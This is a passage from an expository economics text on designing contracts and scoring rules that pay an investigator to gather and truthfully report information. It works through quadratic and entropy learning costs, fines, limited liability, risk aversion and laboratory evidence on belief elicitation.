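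The entropy cost rises more steeply near certainty, so with this cost the quadratic rule produces intermediate amounts of learning. With κ = 1, the investigator does nothing until B reaches about 2.12. He learns until his belief reaches 0.2 or 0.8 when B is 2.31, 0.1 or 0.9 when it is 2.75, and 0.01 or 0.99 when it is 4.69. A judge who got his costs wrong by a fifth could get a very different investigation from the one she wanted. Clemen concludes that the decision maker must know a lot about the expert's costs, and sees this as an argument for keeping experts in-house.

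### Persuasion in reverse

In persuasion theory, the sender's value function is given and the problem is to find the experiment that serves him best. The judge already knows which experiment she wants and must instead find a payment function that makes it the agent's best choice.

Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, describes his own problem in these terms. In his model a principal, such as a government that wants a vaccine tested, pays a researcher according to the result of the experiment. The researcher can't fake or hide the result, so the payment can depend directly on the posterior. Yoder calls the search for the payment function "the reverse" of a persuasion problem, and he gives a test for whether a candidate works. (His researcher's costs are also private, a complication that the test doesn't need.)

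Let v be the value function of whoever chooses the experiment, and take an experiment that leads to posteriors l and h on either side of the prior. It is optimal if and only if the straight line through the graph of v at those two points lies on or above the whole graph:

v(l) + [(v(h) − v(l)) / (h − l)]·(x − l) ≥ v(x) for every x from 0 to 1

Yoder calls this the secant-line condition. The height of the line at the prior is the experiment's expected payoff. If the graph rose above the line somewhere, the chooser could replace l or h with that point and get a line that is higher at the prior. If the graph never rises above the line, no mixture of points on the graph can lie above it.

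The prosecutor's choice passes because the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which has height 2x, is never below his step function. The forensic test, with posteriors of 0.125 and 0.75, fails for him because the line through his payoffs at those posteriors has a height of only 0.6 at 0.5, where his payoff is 1. The investigator who earns 1 for a correct report passes with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 because the line 0.9 − 0.5x is never below his value function. The gap between them is 1.25(x − 0.1)² below 0.5 and 1.25(x − 0.9)² above it.

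The condition also shows how to build a contract. With κ still at 1.25, the investigator's cost curve is 1.25(x − 0.3)². If the judge wants the forensic test itself, the tangent to this curve at 0.75 gives the payments for a report of guilt, and the tangent at 0.125 gives the payments for a report of innocence. Neither tangent rises above the curve, so after costs the investigator never expects more than zero, and he expects exactly zero only at the two posteriors the judge wants. The secant line through those two points is therefore flat at zero, and his expected payoff after costs never rises above it.

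These payments include fines. A report of guilt pays 0.53 if the defendant is guilty and −0.59 if he is innocent, while a report of innocence pays −0.34 if he is guilty and 0.09 if he is innocent. The judge can remove the fines by adding 0.34 to both payments in the guilty state and 0.59 to both in the innocent state. The added amount depends only on whether the defendant is guilty, not on the report, so it doesn't affect what the investigator learns. The contract now pays 0.88 for a correct report of guilt, 0.68 for a correct report of innocence, and nothing for a mistake. Since a correct report of guilt pays more, the investigator will report guilt on weaker evidence than he needed when the two rewards were equal.

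Yoder's principal can use simpler payments because she sees the result of the experiment. She reimburses the researcher for the part of the cost associated with the posterior he reached, plus a linear term. With the quadratic cost and a researcher whose costs she knows, the linear term is zero, so she pays 1.25(x − 0.3)² for a posterior of x. She pays 0.25 for a positive forensic test, 0.04 for a negative one and 0.05 for a result that leaves her at 0.5. These payments exactly cover his costs on every experiment, so he is willing to run the forensic test but doesn't strictly prefer it. They don't depend on the true state. A judge who has only the investigator's word does need the true state to give him a reason to report truthfully, so her payment for each report varies with the state along a tangent to the curve instead of being a single point on it.

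With two states, the judge can choose only the general level of pay in each. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the experiment fixes the difference between any two reports' payments in each state. For the forensic test, the differences are 0.88 if the defendant is guilty and 0.68 if he is innocent. The proof considers small changes to the experiment. If the investigator makes the incriminating result slightly more likely for guilty defendants, he makes the exonerating result less likely for them by the same amount. His expected pay rises in proportion to the difference between the two payments in the guilty state, and at his best choice this gain must equal the extra cost of the change.

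The same construction works for any experiment that stops short of certainty, so Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that, for a finite expected payment, the principal can get the agent to acquire and report whatever information she likes. In the standard economic model of hidden effort, by contrast, there can be levels of effort that the principal cannot induce.

Whether the judge can get certainty depends on the cost function. Under the quadratic cost, she can get full information by paying 1.25 for a correct report. Under the entropy cost, the two payments in the guilty state must differ by κ ln(h/l), which is 2.2κ when the posteriors are l = 0.1 and h = 0.9. This difference grows without limit as l approaches zero, so no contract with finite payments will get the investigator to rule out guilt completely.

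### Do people answer scoring rules honestly?

The theory assumes an agent who works out his expected payment and maximises it. Laboratory tests have mostly examined the part of this assumption that concerns reporting. Subjects receive a probability, or enough information to form one, and the experimenters check whether a scoring rule leads them to report it.

One early worry was that risk aversion would distort reports. Under the quadratic rule, a report near 0.5 pays roughly the same in both states, so a risk-averse person may move her report towards 0.5. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid this problem by paying in chances of a prize instead of money. The experimenter squares the error in the report, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller. Anyone who prefers winning to losing should then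 maximise her chance of winning by reporting honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

They tried the rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the mix of coloured balls in an urn and gave the probability of a particular draw. After ten practice rounds, each played one paid round under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic one. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50 percent under the quadratic rule, as the theory predicts, but not under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the results still held when each person faced only one rule.

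This made the binarized rule popular with experimenters, but doing better than the quadratic rule doesn't mean it is good at getting honest answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether people become more honest when they know how much honest answers pay. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one (two in ten, for example) and then asked them to report that chance, so an honest answer required no calculation. The prize was $8, each student played ten rounds, and each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

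All participants were told that reporting truthfully would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chance for each possible answer, while another saw no numbers.

| | Saw the exact incentives | Saw no numbers |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all rounds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the true chance was 0.5 | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports when it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 | 52.8% | 20.3% |
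| Students who were truthful in every round | 15% | 50% |

The false answers in the informed group leaned towards 0.5 and were off by 17 percentage points on average. In another version, students began with no numbers but saw the chance of winning they had earned after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

The incentives may help explain the false reports. With a true chance of 0.8, an honest report wins with probability 96 percent if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 percent. The student gives up 5 percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one. This looks attractive, and it lowers the overall chance by only one point, to 83 percent. Some students said afterwards that they had stayed near 50–50 because it guaranteed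 a 75 percent chance either way, but their measured attitudes to risk did not predict who did this. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, false reports fell to 32.5 percent, so difficulty with the arithmetic seems to explain only part of the problem.

Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people the same list of paired chances and asked them to choose a pair, given a 20 or 30 percent probability that the red chance would count. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall odds. The quadratic rule did no better in an online test, where 39.2 percent of reports were false among people who saw the incentives and 25.6 percent among those who didn't.

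Later work supports these findings. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review many such experiments and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reporting. A blog post, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, describes an online comparison in which the binarized rule did poorly even among people who were good with numbers, and asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy did about as well or better.

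The judge can't rely on simply asking, because an investigator on a flat fee has nothing to tell her. The people in these experiments had no stake in the answer, and Hossain and Okui warn that their rule stops working if the person reporting cares about the event for reasons other than the payment. They cite a proof that every other scoring rule has the same problem unless whoever is asking knows that person's preferences completely.

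The judge's contract avoids one weakness of the rules in these experiments. Under a quadratic or binarized rule, a small lie barely lowers the investigator's expected payment. The judge's contract allows only two reports, so he can't tell a small lie. If he is 90 percent sure of guilt and reports innocence, his expected payment falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Danz and colleagues recommend moving in this direction, with coarser questions and rewards that differ more sharply.

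But the incentive to learn is still weak. If the investigator stops at posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of going on to 0.1 and 0.9, he keeps 0.7375 instead of 0.75, a loss of less than 2 percent, while the judge's verdicts go from 90 percent correct to 80 percent. Students who gave up a percentage point of their chance of winning for a more comfortable bet might well stop early too, and an experiment that gives people the probability can't detect this.

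## What is the cheapest contract when the agent can be fined?

If the judge pays the investigator 1 for each correct report, he investigates well, but she pays 0.9 on average for work that costs him 0.15. She could save most of that money if she could also fine him.

Suppose the judge can fine the investigator, who has savings or has posted a bond, and a court will enforce the fines. He is risk neutral, so he cares only about the average amount he receives, and he could earn nothing elsewhere. His cost of reaching posterior x is still 1.25(x − 0.3)². The cheapest contract then depends on whether the judge can verify the whole investigation, only its result, or only the truth about the defendant.

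### Paying for the investigation itself

If the judge can observe the whole investigation and pay for it directly, economists call the outcome the *first best*. She chooses as though she were investigating at the agent's cost, and maximises

E[max(x, 1 − x)] − E[1.25(x − 0.3)²]

The investigator maximised this same function when he earned 1 for a correct report, so she wants the investigation he chose then, which gives a posterior of 0.1 with probability 0.75 and 0.9 with probability 0.25. Her expected payoff is 0.75 after paying 0.15 for the investigation, compared with 0.7 if she hires nobody.

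Her contract pays 0.15 if he runs exactly this investigation and nothing if he does anything else. He would refuse any lower fee. In general, the first-best fee is the cost of learning plus whatever the agent could earn elsewhere (Whitmeyer and Zhang). The judge gains only 0.05 from hiring this investigator, so if he had another job worth more than 0.05 to him, she would do better to acquit everyone without hiring him.

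### Paying for the result

A whole investigation is hard to observe because it includes what the investigator would have done if the evidence had come out differently. Yoder gives the example of an attorney who stops after a few documents because they reveal gross negligence. Her client can see that the evidence is strong, but not how long she would have kept looking if those documents had been harmless, so the client can pay for what she found but not for her plan.

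*Incentivizing Information Design* (Rappoport and Somma, 2017) studies contracts of this kind. The principal can verify the result, and so the posterior, but not the experiment that produced it. Our judge can reimburse the cost of the posterior, as Yoder's principal does, but only for the results she wants: 0.05 for a posterior of 0.1, 0.45 for a posterior of 0.9 and nothing for any other. The average payment is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.15, the same as before. The investigator breaks even at both of the posteriors she wants and loses money if his investigation leads to any other. He is indifferent between doing the job and not starting, but a tiny bonus on both payments would make him prefer to do it.

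She can also add a linear term, α(x − 0.3), to the payments. The posterior x averages 0.3, so the term averages zero. It moves money from one result to the other without changing the average payment.

| Linear term | Payment for 0.1 | Payment for 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.25(x − 0.3) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| −0.5(x − 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The contract in the last row, which pays the same fee whatever he finds, works only if the judge can fine him for results she didn't ask for. If she can only refuse to pay for such results, he will aim for posteriors of 0.1 and about 0.45, collect 0.15 after the first and nothing after the second, and make an average profit of about 0.027. To prevent this, she has to fine him for any result between 0.3 and 0.7, and by at least 0.05 for a result of 0.5. The contract in the second row also needs fines, for results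 between 0.1 and 0.3. Only the contract with no linear term works without fines, which is why Rappoport and Somma's principal can get the first best from a risk-neutral agent even when she can't fine him.

### Paying for a report

Suppose the judge cannot check what the investigator says he found, but later learns whether the defendant was guilty. As the previous section explained, the experiment she wants determines how much more he must earn for a correct report than for a wrong one. Call this difference A if the defendant is innocent and B if he is guilty.

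The sizes of A and B come from the straight line that touches the investigator's value function at the two posteriors he chooses, l and h. For the line to have the same slope at both points,

A + B = κ[c′(h) − c′(l)]

and for it to have the same height,

A = κ[h·c′(h) − l·c′(l)] − κ[c(h) − c(l)]

With posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, the first equation gives A + B = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the second gives A = 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. So A and B are both 1, and every contract that produces this investigation pays 1 more for a correct report than for a wrong one, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

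The judge then only has to choose g, the payment for a wrong report when the defendant is guilty, and n, the payment for a wrong report when he is innocent.

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Report guilt | g + 1 | n |
| Report innocence | g | n + 1 |

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that, in general, a contract has one free number per state, however many reports it allows. A judge with three possible culprits, for example, would have three numbers to set.

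When g and n were both zero, the investigator kept 0.75 after his costs. He now keeps 0.75 + 0.3g + 0.7n, and the judge wants this to be zero. Many pairs of numbers would do that, but most of them give him a reason to walk away once he has seen the evidence. If he leaves at posterior x, he has paid for his learning and earned nothing, so his payoff is −1.25(x − 0.3)². This curve peaks at zero when x is 0.3. To make leaving unprofitable, the judge must keep the investigator's line on or above this curve everywhere. The line is

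0.9 − 0.5x + gx + n(1 − x)

If the agent breaks even on average, the line passes through zero at 0.3, where it meets the top of the curve. It can stay above the curve on both sides only if it is flat. A flat line requires g − n = 0.5, which together with the break-even condition gives g = −0.40 and n = −0.90.

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Report guilt | 0.60 | −0.90 |
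| Report innocence | −0.40 | 0.10 |

An investigator who is 90 percent sure of guilt and says so expects a payment of 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45. One who is 90 percent sure of innocence and says so expects 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05. The judge would have paid the same amounts if she could have verified the posteriors herself, and the average is again 0.15, so being unable to check his work or his findings does not raise her expected payment.

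These payments are the heights of the tangents to the investigator's cost curve at 0.1 and 0.9, as in the previous section's contract for the forensic test. The method works for other experiments too, and the agent never gains by leaving. With more states, the curve becomes a surface and the tangents become planes, but the principal still has exactly as many free numbers as she needs. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that a principal who can fine a risk-neutral agent can get any experiment that stops short of certainty at the first-best cost. The result still holds if the agent can choose only from a limited set of tests, since he has fewer ways to depart from her plan.

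This is unusual, because in the standard model of hidden effort, an agent who can leave after seeing his output earns more than his outside option. Suppose a salesman alone knows what he has sold and can quit instead of handing in his figures. Every figure he hands in must pay at least as much as quitting, and some must pay more, or he would have no reason to work. But a lazy salesman sometimes has a good month too, so he expects to earn more than he would by quitting, and the firm must pay a hard-working one at least as much. Under the contract here, only an investigator who has done the work can expect not to lose money. If he reports innocence without looking, he expects 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.40 = −0.05, and if he reports guilt without looking, he expects −0.45.

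The fines are large compared with the fee. An honest investigator who follows the plan still makes a mistake in one case in ten. In 7.5 percent of cases he clears a guilty defendant and pays 0.40, and in 2.5 percent he accuses an innocent one and pays 0.90, which is six times his average earnings. A judge who can't collect such fines needs a different contract, which will usually cost her more.

### Selling the project to the agent

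In economics, a simpler remedy for hidden effort is to sell the agent the project. The agent pays the principal a fixed price and keeps everything the project earns, so he bears the full consequences of his choices. Here the judge would charge the investigator 0.75 for the job and pay him her own payoff, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On net, he receives 0.25 if the verdict is correct and pays 0.75 if it is wrong, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

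This is the contract with g and n both equal to −0.75. The judge doesn't have to work out which investigation she wants or what rewards would produce it, because the contract gives the investigator her problem to solve. She needs to know only how much the job is worth to him. If he must report, the contract works perfectly. His investigation moves his belief to 0.1 or 0.9, he expects 0.15 after either result, and he breaks even after his costs. Whitmeyer and Zhang credit Müller-Itten, Armenter and Stangebye (2021) with showing that a principal can reach the first best when a risk-neutral agent decides only at the outset whether to take part.

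This contract fails if the agent can leave after learning. He then reports only if he is at least 75 percent sure of his report, because otherwise his expected fine exceeds his expected reward. Becoming 90 percent sure of guilt is expensive, because the prior is only 0.3, but becoming sure of innocence is fairly cheap. So he no longer looks for proof of guilt, and learns until his probability of guilt is either 0.05 or 0.45. He reaches 0.05 with probability 0.375, and then reports innocence and expects to receive 0.20. At 0.45 he leaves. On average he receives 0.075 and spends about 0.047 on learning, so he gains about 0.028.

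For the judge, this is worse than hiring nobody. She acquits when the agent reports innocence, and she also acquits when he disappears, because she can infer that he believes guilt is 45 percent likely. She is right 70 percent of the time, the same as without him, but she has paid him 0.075.

The break-even contract in the previous table has the same gaps between correct and wrong reports, but it deducts 0.40 when the defendant is guilty and 0.90 when he is innocent, instead of 0.75 in both cases. This makes reports of guilt more rewarding and easy reports of innocence less rewarding, in line with the cost of reaching each posterior.

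Selling the project can still work when the agent is free to leave, but only by coincidence. For example, if the prior were 0.5 and the cost 1.25(x − 0.5)², the two posteriors would be equally hard to reach, and the line that determines his choices would be flat without any adjustment. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that an arbitrarily small change in the principal's payoffs can stop the sale from working in such a case.

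How much this matters depends on whether agents can leave. Whitmeyer and Zhang think they often can, partly because many of these agreements are informal. They cite a baseball scout who had a more or less word-of-mouth deal with a team, worth $5,000 for a player it didn't already know about. An agent may also be able to take his findings elsewhere. If the investigator could sell his story to a newspaper, the judge would have to leave him at least as well off as if he had investigated for the newspaper from the start.

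A principal may even want her agent to leave. In another of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, the prior is about 0.45, the agent faces the entropy cost with κ = 1, and he has an outside option worth 0.05. The principal earns 1 for a correct decision. If the agent has to stay, her best contract leads him to posteriors of about 0.27 and 0.73 and leaves her with roughly 0.57. She gets about 0.58 from a contract that offers only one report. Under that contract, the agent's posterior ends up at about 0.39 or 0.73, and he reports after the higher one and leaves after the lower one. He also gets slightly more than his outside option. She learns as much from his leaving as she would from a report, and his reward for leaving is the outside option, which she doesn't fund. This works only if losing him costs her little, so a principal who had to pay to replace him would lose the advantage.

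### When the agent dislikes risk

The contract on reports makes the investigator bet on his findings, so he will want extra pay if he is risk averse. To see how much, suppose that money m gives him utility 2(1 − e^(−m/2)), and measure his cost of learning in the same units of utility. He would pay about 0.24 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses him 1 unit.

If the judge can pay for the investigation itself, she gives the agent a fixed sum of 0.156, which is worth 0.15 to him in utility. This is the new first best. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that she can't reach it when the payment can depend only on his report and the state, unless she wants him to learn nothing. Because the agent is risk-averse, a payment that varies must be higher on average to give him the same average utility. Only a constant payment can therefore achieve the first-best cost, but it gives him no reason to investigate.

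Rappoport and Somma's principal doesn't face this dilemma, because she can verify the posterior. She uses the contract in the last row of the earlier table, which pays the investigator the same sum for a posterior of 0.1 or 0.9 and fines him for anything in between. His posterior never lands in between, so he never pays the fine and bears no risk. Under the report contract he bears risk even when he does everything right, because he still doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty.

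Risk aversion and a ban on fines together usually keep Rappoport and Somma's principal from reaching the first best, though neither does so alone. Without fines she has to pay more for results that cost more to produce, which makes the agent's pay risky again. The exception is what Rappoport and Somma call a "symmetric" experiment, in which every result costs the same to produce. For example, posteriors of 0.1 and 0.5 each cost 0.05, so a flat payment of 0.05 covers both. The worst cases are experiments that usually find nothing and occasionally find something conclusive, because nearly all of the pay then depends on a rare event, and a risk-averse agent doesn't value such a gamble highly.

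The table gives the lowest average payment that gets this risk-averse investigator to learn enough to move his belief to 0.1 or 0.9. If he were risk neutral, every figure would be 0.150.

| What the judge can pay for | Can he leave after learning? | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation | Yes or no | 0.156 |
| The posterior | No | 0.156 |
| The posterior | Yes | 0.164 |
| The report and the state | No | 0.175 |
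| The report and the state | Yes | 0.182 |

The agent earns a rent, meaning more than his costs and his outside option, only if he can leave. If he can't, the judge holds his rent to zero, and the extra money only compensates him for risk. If he can, she could still use the break-even payments, now measured in utility, but they expose him to so much risk that they would cost her 0.184. She does better to adjust them slightly, which reduces the risk but leaves him ahead by 0.0014 in utility in this example. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a risk-averse agent who is free to leave normally earns some rent of this kind.

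The investigation was worth only 0.044 to the judge after the first-best payment, and the increase from 0.156 to 0.182 takes away more than half of that. She would now do slightly better to ask for a less thorough investigation, with posteriors of 0.15 and 0.85.

### Would many agents do better than one?

One way to spread the risk might be to have a hundred investigators each make a small bet, instead of one investigator making a large one. People usually worry less about small bets.

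Dividing the work between risk-neutral agents does no harm. Suppose one investigator learns until his posterior is 0.1 or 0.5, each with probability one half, at a cost of 0.05. If he reaches 0.5, a second investigator learns until hers is 0.1 or 0.9, at a cost of 0.20. Together they reach 0.1 with probability 0.75 and 0.9 with probability 0.25. The expected cost is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, the same as for one person. Costs that add up this way, whatever belief each stage starts from, are called *uniformly posterior separable*. The quadratic and entropy costs both have this property.

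Bloedel and Segal (2023), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, study a principal who buys information from a population of agents under such costs. She can use any payment scheme based on reports and the state, including schemes that unfold over time. They find that prediction markets reach the first best if the agents are risk neutral. This can happen in a simple market where traders announce probabilities in turn. Once the truth is known, each trader is paid the amount by which his announcement scores better than the previous one. If the market uses a quadratic score multiplied by 1.25, a trader whose learning moves his belief from 0.3 to x expects to earn 1.25(x − 0.3)², which exactly equals his cost of learning. Bloedel and Segal rely on a general link of this kind between proper scoring rules and costs of learning.

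With risk-averse agents, they find that no mechanism can come close to the first-best cost, however many agents there are and however little each contributes. The quadratic cost shows why paying each agent for his own small part doesn't help. An investigator who starts at 0.5 and learns to 0.5 + s or 0.5 − s has a cost of 1.25s², and for small s the contract pays him about 1.25s if he is right and fines him about as much if he is wrong. If each investigator learns only a tenth as far, his cost falls to a hundredth, so the judge needs about a hundred times as many of them. The variance of each investigator's pay also falls to a hundredth, and the compensation people want for a small risk is proportional to its variance. The hundred risk premiums therefore add up to about the same as the original one.

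Bloedel and Segal's result is much broader than this calculation, since it also rules out schemes that compare agents' reports with one another. They attribute the loss to moral hazard combined with adverse selection. The principal can't see how much the agents learn or what they find. If she could verify what each agent found, she could pay flat sums for the right results, as Rappoport and Somma's principal does, and the agents would bear no risk.

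## What changes when the agent cannot be made to pay?

The judge's break-even contract fines the investigator 0.90 for accusing an innocent defendant and 0.40 for clearing a guilty one. The investigator may not have the money, or no court may be willing to collect it. Suppose he has *limited liability*, meaning that no payment in the contract can be negative. He is still risk neutral and can still choose any investigation at a cost of 1.25(x − 0.3)². Assume for now that he could earn nothing elsewhere.

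### Removing the fines

If the judge removes the fines, she also has to change the other payments, because posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 still require a gap of 1 between correct and wrong reports in each state. The smallest payments that preserve both gaps are 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. She is back to the contract that costs her 0.9 on average instead of 0.15, and the investigator keeps a rent of 0.75.

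The rent is the average of the fines she has given up. She adds 0.40 to both payments in the break-even contract when the defendant is guilty and 0.90 to both when he is innocent, so the rent is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.75.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the cheapest contract has this form whenever the outside option is low. In each state, the principal sets the lowest payment to zero, and the gaps then determine the others. Their result generalises one from *Procuring Unverifiable Information* (Sharma, Tsakas and Voorneveld, 2025), which first studied the problem with two states.

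The agent's freedom to refuse the job doesn't constrain the judge here because, as Xia points out, an agent with limited liability and an outside option of zero can accept any contract, learn nothing, send some fixed report and be no worse off. If our investigator reports innocence every time without looking, he is right 70 percent of the time and earns 0.70. The judge can't make him investigate unless doing so leaves him with at least 0.70.

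The ban on fines raises the judge's payment only because she also cannot verify the investigator's posterior. She would pay 0.15 if she could either impose fines or verify the posterior, but she can do neither and pays six times as much.

The investigation is worth 0.2 to the judge because it raises the share of correct verdicts from 70 to 90 percent. She won't pay 0.9 for it, so she acquits everyone, even though it costs only 0.15 to carry out.

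### What the judge buys instead

She might do better with a different investigation. With the quadratic cost, the two equations for the gaps simplify. To get posteriors of l and h, she must pay

A = 1.25(h² − l²) for a correct report of innocence

B = 1.25[(1 − l)² − (1 − h)²] for a correct report of guilt

and nothing for a wrong report. The posterior h has probability (0.3 − l)/(h − l). Weighting A and B by how often the investigator earns them gives her average payment:

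P(l, h) = 1.25(0.7h² + 0.3l² + 0.3h − 0.3l − hl)

For posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, the bracket is 0.72 and the payment is 0.9, as before.

Small investigations are especially bad value for the judge. An investigation that leads to posteriors of 0.2 and 0.4 costs the investigator 0.0125, but she has to pay him 0.13 for it, and it is useless to her because she acquits at both. An investigation can change her verdict only if the upper posterior is above 0.5. She must then pay at least 0.2 for a correct report of innocence, even if the lower posterior is barely below 0.3 and the investigation almost never changes her verdict. An investigator who always reports innocence would collect that payment 70 percent of the time, so she pays at least 0.14 on average. If her payoff from a correct verdict is 1, no investigation is worth its price to her.

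If her stakes are four times as large, a correct verdict is worth 4 and a wrong one is still worth 0. She expects 2.80 if she hires nobody and acquits everyone. If she could fine the investigator, she would want the whole truth, which would cost 0.2625 and leave her with about 3.74. Without fines, the whole truth costs 1.25, because she must pay 1.25 for every correct report and every report is correct. That leaves her with 2.75, which is less than she expects if she hires nobody.

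Her best choice lies in between. Suppose first that she keeps the lower posterior at 0, so that she acquits only people who are certainly innocent. The share of correct verdicts is then 1.3 − 0.3/h, and her payoff after paying the investigator is

4(1.3 − 0.3/h) − 1.25(0.7h² + 0.3h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.2/h² = 1.75h + 0.375, so h is about 0.816. The lower posterior should be 0, because if she raised it by 0.01, she would lose about 0.020 from worse verdicts and save only about 0.014 on the investigator.

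| Posteriors | Correct verdicts | Payoff before paying | Payment with fines | Net with fines | Payment without fines | Net without fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 70% | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% | 3.60 | 0.15 | 3.45 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| 0 and 0.816 | 93% | 3.73 | 0.19 | 3.54 | 0.89 | 2.84 |
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 4.00 | 0.26 | 3.74 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

Economists call the third row the *second best*, which is the best the judge can do given what she can't observe or enforce. Out of 100 defendants, the investigator accuses all 30 who are guilty and about 7 who are innocent. He receives 0.83 for a correct report of innocence and 1.21 for a correct report of guilt. Hiring him raises the judge's payoff by only 0.04, while he keeps 0.69 after his costs.

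She gives up certainty about guilt but keeps certainty about innocence. The investigator will check an incriminating result carefully only if a false accusation costs him something. She can't fine him, so he can lose only the reward he would have earned for clearing an innocent person. A more reliable accusation therefore requires a larger reward for clearing people, and she pays that reward often because most defendants are innocent. When h falls from 1 to 0.816, the reward for a correct report of innocence drops from 1.25 to 0.83, while the reward for a correct report of guilt barely changes. She saves 0.36 in payments and loses 0.27 from mistaken convictions.

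The prosecutor's investigation in the persuasion model has the same structure, but he stops at a posterior of 0.5 to get as many convictions as he can, while the judge stops at 0.816 because of what more information would cost her.

Limited liability also changes when she hires the investigator. With fines, she hires him once a correct verdict is worth more than 0.5 to her and buys full information once it is worth 1.25. Without fines, those thresholds rise to about 3.82 and 7.08. When the value of a correct verdict passes 3.82, she goes straight from buying nothing to buying posteriors of 0 and about 0.80, whereas with fines she begins with a small investigation.

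Without fines, every payment is proportional to the investigator's cost parameter κ, so cutting κ to a quarter has the same effect on her choice as quadrupling her stakes. With a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict, she would hire an investigator whose κ was below about 0.33.

### When the agent has somewhere else to go

If the investigator has a well-paid alternative, the judge must offer him a higher fee anyway, and she can deduct the fines from it. If his outside option is worth 0.9, for example, she can add 0.9 to all four payments in the break-even contract. The largest fine was 0.90, so no payment is negative after the change. He earns exactly his costs plus his outside option, which is what she would pay if she could observe the investigation.

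Whitmeyer and Zhang turn this into a general condition for two states. Let v₀ be the outside option. The principal can get posteriors l and h at the first-best cost if and only if v₀/κ reaches a threshold, which is the largest fine in the break-even contract divided by κ. For the judge's quadratic cost, the condition is

v₀/κ ≥ max{h² − 0.09, (1 − l)² − 0.49}

The first term comes from the fine for accusing an innocent person and the second from the fine for clearing a guilty one. For posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, the terms are 0.72 and 0.32. With κ = 1.25, the outside option must be at least 0.72 × 1.25 = 0.9.

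The threshold rises as the two posteriors move apart. If the principal can get one experiment at the first-best cost, she can also get any less informative one at its first-best cost. Any positive outside option is enough for some experiments, but these may be too uninformative to change her decision. If the investigator's outside option is 0.1, the judge can get posteriors no further apart than about 0.245 and 0.412 at the first-best cost, and she acquits at both. She can get an experiment that might change the verdict at its first-best cost only if the investigator's outside option is above 0.2.

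Below the threshold, the cheapest contract depends on whether the agent would be tempted to leave after learning. The table shows what the judge pays for posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. In every row, the judge pays nothing for a false accusation.

| Outside option | Payment for clearing a guilty defendant | Average payment | First-best payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
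| 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |

When the investigator's outside option is at most 0.7, he has no reason to leave, and the judge uses the same contract as when he had no alternative. A better alternative within this range doesn't make the judge worse off, because it only reduces the part of his pay that counts as rent.

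Above 0.7, the agent would gain by changing his investigation and leaving when the result was unclear. The judge has to make staying more attractive, and the cheapest way is to pay him something even when he clears a guilty defendant. She still pays nothing for a false accusation, because it carried the larger of the two fines and removing that fine already took the most money. In other cases, she may instead pay him something for a false accusation and nothing for clearing a guilty defendant.

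If the agent couldn't leave after learning, the principal would only need to get him to accept the job. The contract that pays 1 for a correct report leaves him 0.75 after his costs, so an outside option of 0.75 would be enough to reduce his rent to zero.

When the judge reaches the first-best cost, the investigator earns no more than his costs and his outside option, but her payment isn't necessarily lower. She pays 1.05 to an investigator with an outside option of 0.9, and 0.90 to one with no alternative.

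### The price of information through an agent

A principal deciding what to ask for needs to know what each experiment will cost her, including the rent. Xia calls this the indirect cost of information, and Sharma and colleagues call it the proxy cost. Both give exact formulas for it. For the judge, it is P(l, h), which is the sum of the investigator's learning cost and his rent:

1.25(h − 0.3)(0.3 − l) + 0.7 × 1.25(h² − 0.09) + 0.3 × 1.25[(1 − l)² − 0.49]

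The last two terms are the fines she can't collect, weighted by the probability of each state.

Sharma and colleagues found that this cost, unlike the agent's own, need not be posterior-separable or rise when the experiment becomes more informative. Without posterior separability, there may be no fixed price for each posterior.

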